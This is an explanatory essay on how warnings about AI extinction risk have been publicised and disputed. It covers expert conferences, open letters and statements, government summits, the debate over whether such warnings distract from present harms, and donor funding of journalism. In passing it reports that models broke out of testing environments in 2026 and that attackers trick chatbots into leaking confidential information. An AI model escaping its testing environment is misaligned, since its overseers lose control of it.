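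About 70 researchers attended. The organising committee included Horvitz, Selman and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky sat on its panel. Other sessions covered jobs, law and the route to human-level AI, and the afternoons began with two hours of discussion on the beach.

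The Future of Life Institute kept reporters out of its conference so that people would speak candidly, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). It also used a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The rule normally lets participants repeat what they heard without saying who said it, but here nobody could share another person's remarks without permission.

A week later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which recommended research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". The letter mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty, and its most negative phrase was "potential pitfalls". Hundreds of people signed within days, and the count later reached 11,251. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most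 eminent researchers in the field, as well as five members of MIRI's staff.

The press treated this mild document as an alarm. Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), on the technology site CNET, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind, though he put it decades away. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) ran a picture of the Terminator. Some outlets did better, such as the science news site Phys.org, whose headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), described the letter accurately.

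In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a columnist accused CNET and the BBC of covering the institute's letter without interviewing anyone who had worked on it. Selman told the columnist that the letter was meant to calm the press, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but a takeover. After Musk pledged $10 million for safety research and talked about scenarios from which civilisation might never recover, the columnist added an update admitting that he might have underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

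These stories are a problem for the case for restraint. The experts had met in private, agreed on careful wording and published it promptly, but newspapers still caricatured them. Advocates of restraint can plausibly blame the earlier warnings from Musk and Hawking, which gave reporters a ready-made story, or argue that the organisers should have briefed journalists before the letter appeared. The letter also did much better with scientists, the audience the organisers most wanted to reach, than with newspapers.

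Selman also told his two audiences different things. In the closed session he said progress seemed to be "accelerating dramatically", while in public he stressed how little the takeover scenario worried his colleagues. The remarks are compatible, since better machine vision need not lead to a takeover, but a newspaper reader that January would have seen only the calmer one.

### Asilomar again, 2017

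The institute's next conference, at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, was more than twice as large. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names more than 150 participants, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch each sent someone. Attendance was again by invitation, but the organisers were less secretive. Under a "FrieNDA", their pun on the non-disclosure agreement, they posted talks online with the speaker's approval and expected to post almost all of them.

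This time the organisers measured agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they gathered proposals from existing reports, condensed them into a list and sent it to participants for comment. Small groups at the conference then rewrote the principles, sometimes producing rival versions. Finally, the organisers asked all the attendees about every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

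A 90% threshold favours sentences that people can read in different ways. One principle was that, without a consensus, researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed with the principle, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He considered that idea a distraction from job loss and terrorism.

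The list of twenty-three principles was too long for a headline, and some outlets led with Musk's and Hawking's endorsements instead. The list proved useful in March 2023, when the institute published its pause letter. In the first paragraph, it quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" and added that nobody was doing so. The heads of several laboratories had been at the conference, so they could hardly dismiss the standard as an outsider's invention.

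### How a joint statement makes news

Newspapers report events, so they have little to report when scientists slowly come to agree. A joint statement gives them an event to cover, with a date and a list of signatories.

The drafters begin by cutting the statement down. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). His one-sentence statement of May 2023 had 22 words. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that even the preamble explaining why it was so short was more than twice as long.

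The organisers then collect names, starting with those that will attract others. Hendrycks's group first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google. It then spread to the laboratories. Surprising names make news, and in 2023 the surprise was that company heads were warning about their own products. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute got Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, to sign the same call for a ban on superintelligence. The institute sought Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters, according to the Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025).

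Reporters often receive the text early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set hour. This gives them time to call signatories. It also leads many outlets to publish at once, which makes the story look bigger. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is timestamped 12:01 a.m. New York time, which suggests an embargo.

The method depends on a reliable list of names. Before the embargo on the March 2023 pause letter lifted, reporters could see Sam Altman and Bill Gates listed among the top signatories, but both signatures were fake. Gorrell reported in *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the institute removed them and promised stricter checks, but Altman's name then reappeared and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. The institute then stopped displaying new names while it caught up on checking them. Two months later, the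 Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

A press release gives reporters quotations and, ideally, a comparison that everyone understands. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentioned Oppenheimer, cited a poll and carried the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed to a weaker claim, that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One can put two dangers on the same list of priorities without thinking them equally large or likely. The organisers themselves exaggerated the statement in their headline, which also left out pandemics.

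In 2025 the Future of Life Institute also released a poll with its statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a copy of the launch press release under a later date, reports that only 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% would include anyone who was unsure.

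| Statement | Request | Length | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Several paragraphs | Hundreds within days, later 11,251 |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Several paragraphs | Over 1,100 at launch, later 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Treating extinction risk as a global priority | 22 words | Over 350 at launch |
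| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 30 words | Over 700 at launch, later 134,015 |

The signature totals are a poor guide to expert support because the Future of Life Institute lets members of the public sign its letters. An earlier count for the 2025 statement, 71,390, also included 5,000 names from another group's petition. Press reports on launch day counted prominent signatories instead. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700, and Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reported more than 800.

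Who signed each text is more revealing. The pause letter made a specific demand, and few people at the leading laboratories signed it. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it. Within two days, four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The one-sentence extinction statement in May made no specific demand, and the heads of three leading laboratories signed it. In 2025, when the demand was a ban, Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. LeCun, who had signed the mild letter of 2015, had not signed the extinction statement when it came out.

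A short text can win wide agreement, but largely because it leaves out what people disagree about. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 made it much harder for reporters to write that only cranks worried about extinction. Hendrycks had intended this, since he believed many researchers were hiding such worries. But the statement did not settle how likely extinction was or what anyone should do about it, and advocates of restraint want experts to settle those questions first.

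### The government summits

Governments took up the format in November 2023, when Britain invited about 100 politicians, executives and researchers to Bletchley Park. Their discussions were largely closed, but many reporters waited nearby for the communiqué and the speeches. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

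The summits' names changed as their emphasis did. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. In May 2024 the AI Seoul Summit added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, though 16 companies also promised there to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. A year later Delhi held the AI Impact Summit under the motto "people, planet, progress", with a vast public exhibition alongside the leaders' meetings.

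Scientists kept a role in the process after Bletchley. Bengio led an international group of experts who reviewed the evidence on the risks of advanced AI and published reports shortly before the Paris and Delhi summits. Advocates of restraint want a regular account of where experts agree and differ, and these reports are probably the closest anyone has come to one. But the reports did not keep safety at the top of the agenda. Several leaders returned to the subject at the United Nations in September 2026, calling for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions.

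### Who chose the experts?

An obvious objection to closed meetings is that nobody elected the participants. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yet it had asked several such leaders to help plan its first conference, held in Puerto Rico in 2015. Four of the eleven members of the organising committee worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and a fifth, Horvitz, worked for Microsoft.

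The guest list may have affected what the meeting overlooked. Bloomberg Businessweek's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (2023) found no mention in the 2015 documents of industrial-scale misinformation or the risk that self-interested companies would dominate AI. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the institute who had been in San Juan, explained that giant companies were not yet competing. That is partly fair, since the omission looks worse in hindsight, but perhaps nobody wanted to raise the subject in front of Google. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the rules that let people speak freely also kept the discussions off the public record.

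The 2009 panel, drawn almost entirely from within the field, is a more serious example. If newspapers had printed its reassurance as the panel wished, they would have given readers an expert consensus that the experts soon began to abandon.

Defenders reply that these meetings had no power to decide anything. The participants published their conclusions, and anyone who disagreed could say so. This answers the charge of secrecy well, but it answers the charge of setting the agenda less well, because someone has already decided which problems a document covers by the time outsiders see it. Inviting civil liberties and human rights groups in 2017 helped a little, though each had one voice among more than 150. The format has not become more accountable since. In April 2026 more than 100 experts discussed AI in nuclear and biological security at Asilomar. The conference's secretariat then adopted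 *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) on the basis of the discussions and issued them in its own name.

Elected governments can claim an authority that the Future of Life Institute's guests lacked, but they moved safety down the agenda between the Bletchley and Delhi summits. Anyone who wants experts to settle the question first therefore has to explain why politicians would listen to them afterwards. The institute itself now gives the public a larger role. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions for lifting the proposed ban, scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's opening summary left out the second condition.

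## The case that extinction coverage distracts from present harms

Those who appeal directly to voters and those who prefer private expert meetings both want the world to take extinction seriously, but other critics think this attention does damage. Many of these critics study harm that AI already causes, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited work by several of them in its pause letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

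Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They wrote that companies were already exploiting workers and taking other people's data, while synthetic media spread and power became concentrated in a few hands. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output.

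The four wanted gig workers, artists, migrants who face automated border controls, and people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output to have a say in decisions about AI. They did not want to leave those decisions to academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the letter's fears one at a time. They were more worried about careless reliance on AI than about floods of propaganda. The technology site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Instead of machines taking every job, they expected workers to lose power in subtler ways,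 and pointed to those who had filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. They thought machines escaping control was a less urgent problem than attackers, who could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential information. Worries about extinction, they wrote, had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from such problems.

They also said alarm can do harm even when it doesn't distract from other problems. If the public thinks of a model as a kind of weapon, its maker has an excuse to keep outsiders from examining it. OpenAI had cited misuse when it released GPT-4 with very little information about how it worked, and academics can't easily find security holes in a system they can't inspect.

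Some of this argument has dated. Narayanan and Kapoor classed loss of control as a speculative risk and security failures as a real one, but in the summer of 2026 models broke out of testing environments and entered real computer systems, which involved both. Those incidents were far from extinction, but they make it harder to call loss of control "imaginary".

Lennard's (2026) argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* is compatible with the danger being real. She was writing in The Intercept a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had just joined the calls for a slowdown. Whether or not they were sincere, she argued, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms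 was growing across party lines. The same day, Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blamed the press. He thought its obsession with doomsday was hiding the collapse of the regulators meant to protect the public.

Prominent people who warn about extinction have sometimes invited this criticism. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter", according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026). The remark is true, but without some estimate of how likely extinction is, it would justify ignoring any other problem.

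Critics who call extinction coverage a distraction may mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or surveillance. They may also mean that newsrooms, legislatures and funders devote their limited pages, hearings and money to the wrong danger. Researchers call both effects displacement, but one can happen without the other, since voters could keep worrying about bias while their representatives spent the year on superintelligence. The accusation that companies issue warnings to advertise their products is about motive, and it could be true even if the warnings diverted nobody's attention.

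### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and the researchers balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

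The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One group saw five headlines, each with the opening lines of its article, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines, which were originally real, in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

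Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up probability with severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

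The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. If the critics were right that such coverage distracts individual readers from present harms, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

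| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
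| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Only one of the seven changes is a fall, and its p-value is 0.001 above the usual threshold for statistical significance. A similar fall in the third experiment would have contradicted the article's title, but the rating rose slightly. The two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance, possibly because the experiments were designed differently. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen immediate harm, while those in the third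 rated the whole list.

So "do not distract" means that the researchers found no consistent fall, which is weaker than showing that there was none. The published figures for the third experiment imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in impact of about −0.2 to +0.4 on the ten-point scale, and the interval for likelihood is similar. The researchers could easily have missed a fall of a tenth of a point, but almost certainly not a fall of half a point, which critics would have good reason to worry about.

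A bigger problem with the questions is that a participant can give both dangers nine out of ten. Displacement is a claim about salience, which one danger can gain at the other's expense. Ruth, the nurse who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but worries more about her rent, might rate every risk on the list highly, and her ratings wouldn't show which one she would raise with her representative. The first two experiments also included a ranking task, which is closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi rest their conclusion on the ratings.

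The experiments also tested the effect of only five headlines, which is very little compared with years of coverage. By February 2024, after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, even the control group had probably seen plenty of headlines about extinction. If the coverage of 2023 had already displaced other worries, it would have done so equally in every group, and comparing the groups could not have detected it.

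Hoes put the finding more carefully in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems. That is about what the data support. Narayanan, one of the original critics, praised the article when it appeared and wrote that he had been wrong about distraction, but that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and not because of this study. He thought the institutional version of the argument had failed as well. In his view, campaigners on extinction and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

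*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, doesn't go that far. It accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Surveys of attitudes can't settle those questions, because readers' beliefs don't automatically determine how much space newspapers give a topic or what legislatures hold hearings on.

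### Laws, grants and research papers

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the institutional argument as a set of premises. The premises are that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The conclusion is that such talk distracts from present harm.

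The philosophers found the argument largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI, for instance, had grown almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than fear of extinction does. They also pointed out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. And Newsom's record shows only that a politician can attend to both subjects, not how many more bills on present harms would have reached his desk if nobody had mentioned extinction.

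Some of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues cite comes from Erich Grunewald, who looked in late 2023 for signs that present harms had lost ground after that spring's warnings. Grunewald worked in AI governance and stood closer to the people worried about extinction. He compared several indicators:

- Policy: Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The Bletchley summit pointed the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction.
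- Funding: In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five.
- Searches: Google searches for most present harms, and for the people who campaign on them, held steady or rose. In a statistical model, more interest in extinction went with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

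Grunewald called each strand weak on its own. The period was only a few months long, and foundations can take longer to change their priorities. ChatGPT had also raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the extinction warnings. The comparison was a reasonably good reply to people who said in 2023 that displacement was already happening, but it offered little evidence about the following years.

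Some of the later evidence comes from American state legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted that year's state AI bills by subject. Bills on frontier or foundation models, the largest general-purpose systems, made up 2.9%, and bills on AI safety another 5.4%. High-risk automated decisions accounted for 11.7%, employment 9.6% and health 8.8%. In 2026 legislators turned to chatbots. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, of which at least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category of AI legislation. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) reported that six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar that year.

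AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI by October 2026. California's legislature had also passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would bar employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system's output. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September, when *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) called the ban the first of its kind in the country.

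It is hard to find a legislature here that has focused mainly on superintelligence. But bill counts give strong and weak laws equal weight, and one law on frontier AI could matter more than ten on chatbots. They also leave out bills that nobody had time to draft. Existential risk does not seem to dominate the press either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news in 27 countries, found that existential risks were a small part of the AI risks reported.

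The critics' best numbers come from academic research. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Work on AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%, while work on AI ethics, which includes most research on present harms, stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had fallen to 4.2% of papers at the mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing.

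The details do not fit very well with the idea that safety research displaced ethics research. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled over the six years, from 318 to 1,213. Most of the safety papers had little to do with catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 28 dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which is too few to have crowded out very much.

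Silva has a stronger point about what safety research leaves out. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics category. But the same gap appears in the rules that AI companies publish about when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. These rules typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most don't require a company to act when its model discriminates. NVIDIA's and Cohere's rules are exceptions. If nobody had worried about extinction, though, companies might have written no rules at all.

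### Are the warnings advertising?

Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that insiders who say their product could end humanity are really saying that their work matters more than anyone else's and deserves unprecedented investment. Narayanan and Kapoor had used "criti-hype" to mean criticism that exaggerates a product's power. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

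A writer in The Nation asked why Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over new regulations if he thought AI was so dangerous. Altman had also proposed that only companies able to invest in safety should develop AI, which would suit OpenAI because it could already make that investment.

The marketing theory is plausible for companies, even though businesses usually play down the harm they do, as Swoboda and colleagues note of the tobacco and energy industries. Deadliness doesn't help sell cigarettes, but the AI ability that frightens people is often the one customers pay for. For example, a model that can break into a bank can also find the bank's weaknesses for a fee.

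The argument that extinction warnings are advertising fits individual employees less well. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most sought-after employers in the industry. Bode discounted him as a 27-year-old who had been at Anthropic for four months. That is accurate but leaves out his earlier work. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Stanciuc, Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet, an admission companies rarely make in advertising.

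Making a sacrifice to give a warning is good evidence that someone is sincere, but poor evidence that they are right. According to Silva, Gebru, who warned about present harms, lost her job at Google over "Stochastic Parrots". Since people on both sides have made sacrifices, sacrifice can't settle which danger is greater.

Companies have behaved more ambiguously. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that the company's restrictive agreements kept staff from alerting regulators to safety problems. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of risk, which would be odd if it were using risk to promote its products. But a company could easily welcome vague warnings about future AI while fearing specific warnings about its own recent conduct.

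The executives who signed the extinction statement and kept building AI may have been advertising, or they may have believed that their rivals would build the same thing anyway, less carefully. The signature fits both explanations because it required nothing of them. Support for a binding law is better evidence of their motives. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on frontier models but in 2026 endorsed the one in Illinois, which requires outside audits from 2028, according to Engine. An established company can afford auditors more easily than a newcomer can, so this endorsement may also have been self-interested.

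Lennard, one of the critics, noted that AI shares had fallen during the warnings of September 2026. Investors were not rushing to buy, which counts against the marketing theory. It is only slight evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and the fall covered just a few days.

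## The case that the alarm is overstated and funded by interested parties

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction mostly suspect the AI companies. Others suspect a few wealthy donors who sincerely fear extinction and pay for research, campaigning and journalism about it. This funding can mislead people even if nobody lies. A reader who finds the same warning in a scientific paper, an open letter, a magazine and a YouTube video may mistake them for four independent judgments, not knowing that the same donors helped pay for all of them.

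Agreement is good evidence only when people have reached their views independently. The donors can weaken that evidence without changing anyone's mind. If they give jobs to people who already share their fears, readers will hear those fears more often than informed opinion would justify.

### A network of donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and its culture, has spent years mapping the groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), she counts hundreds of these groups and traces much of their money to a small circle in effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good. The circle includes Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency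 exchange FTX. By her estimate, these donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. The largest share came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

The foundation's grants reach people who might seem independent of one another. It has paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it backs a programme that places reporters in newsrooms. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) cites a Politico report that the foundation also "effectively created" an institute that funded fellows working on AI in Democratic Senate offices. A Senate aide could therefore have read a reporter's article about a researcher's findings when Moskovitz's money had helped fund all three posts.

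Weiss-Blatt wrote in the Techdirt article *2023* that the movement's ideas about existential risk "took over" the AI industry, media coverage and regulation that year. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that reporters should tell readers about effective altruists and the related rationalist community, because they have shaped the discussion of AI risk. That seems reasonable, since a reporter would normally mention that a critic of sugar taxes worked for a soft drinks company.

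David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, went much further in November 2025. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show that donors caused the gap.

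Distrustful Americans mostly don't share the donors' main worry, though one would expect them to if donors had manufactured the distrust. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story also printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people's worries are cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

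This objection does not refute Weiss-Blatt's description of the movement as "top down", because a top-down movement can still fail to persuade people. But her $1 billion figure includes technical research, so it does not measure spending on publicity. Concern about AI's dangers also predates most of the funding. Yudkowsky's institute had turned to the subject by 2005, when Facebook was about a year old, although another rich investor, Peter Thiel, soon helped pay for its conferences.

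### Is the danger exaggerated?

A donor's wealth doesn't make the warnings they fund wrong, so critics also need to show that the danger is exaggerated. The Washington Post story reported in April 2026 that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think doomsday forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. Someone could accept all of that and still put the eventual risk at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. The forecasts also mostly concern systems nobody has built yet.

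Critics think journalists make the fear look better supported than it is. In an April 2026 Techdirt post, Weiss-Blatt accused the documentary *The AI Doc* of false balance because it treated Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, as the equal of Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist. Her complaint about credentials is fair, but it would be much harder to make about Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the extinction statement.

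In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation posts by telling a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He thought that fears of data centres and of change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms. He did not blame donors, and his argument does not depend on Moskovitz's donations.

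Michael and Sacks had interests of their own, so if readers should discount warnings because of who pays for them, they should discount these men's reassurance too. Michael leads the Pentagon's effort to speed up the military's use of AI, and he had helped run negotiations with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, over safeguards on that use. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that the talks broke down, that the Pentagon declared the company a threat to the supply chain, and that Anthropic sued. Sacks came to the subject from venture capital and later launched a political fund-raising group focused on AI.

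### The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism

The dispute over donors' influence on the press has centred on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Its main programme lasts a year and begins with three months of remote training and a week-long meeting. Fellows then spend nine months as full-time reporters in a newsroom, with Tarbell paying their salaries. Tarbell's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before the newsrooms interview them.

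Time has had four fellows, and Bloomberg, The Verge, the Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times have also taken part. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows' work.

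Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%), Jaan Tallinn $2.1 million, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund about $593,000, and the Future of Life Institute $150,000.

In a 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism said that newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists were sceptical about large risks from it. It attributed this scepticism mainly to journalists not having studied the evidence. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood the "societal-scale risks", and it hoped to support 10,000 stories by 2030. Tarbell could hold these views without interfering in its reporters' work, but critics are right that it does not start from a neutral position.

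#### The NBC News story

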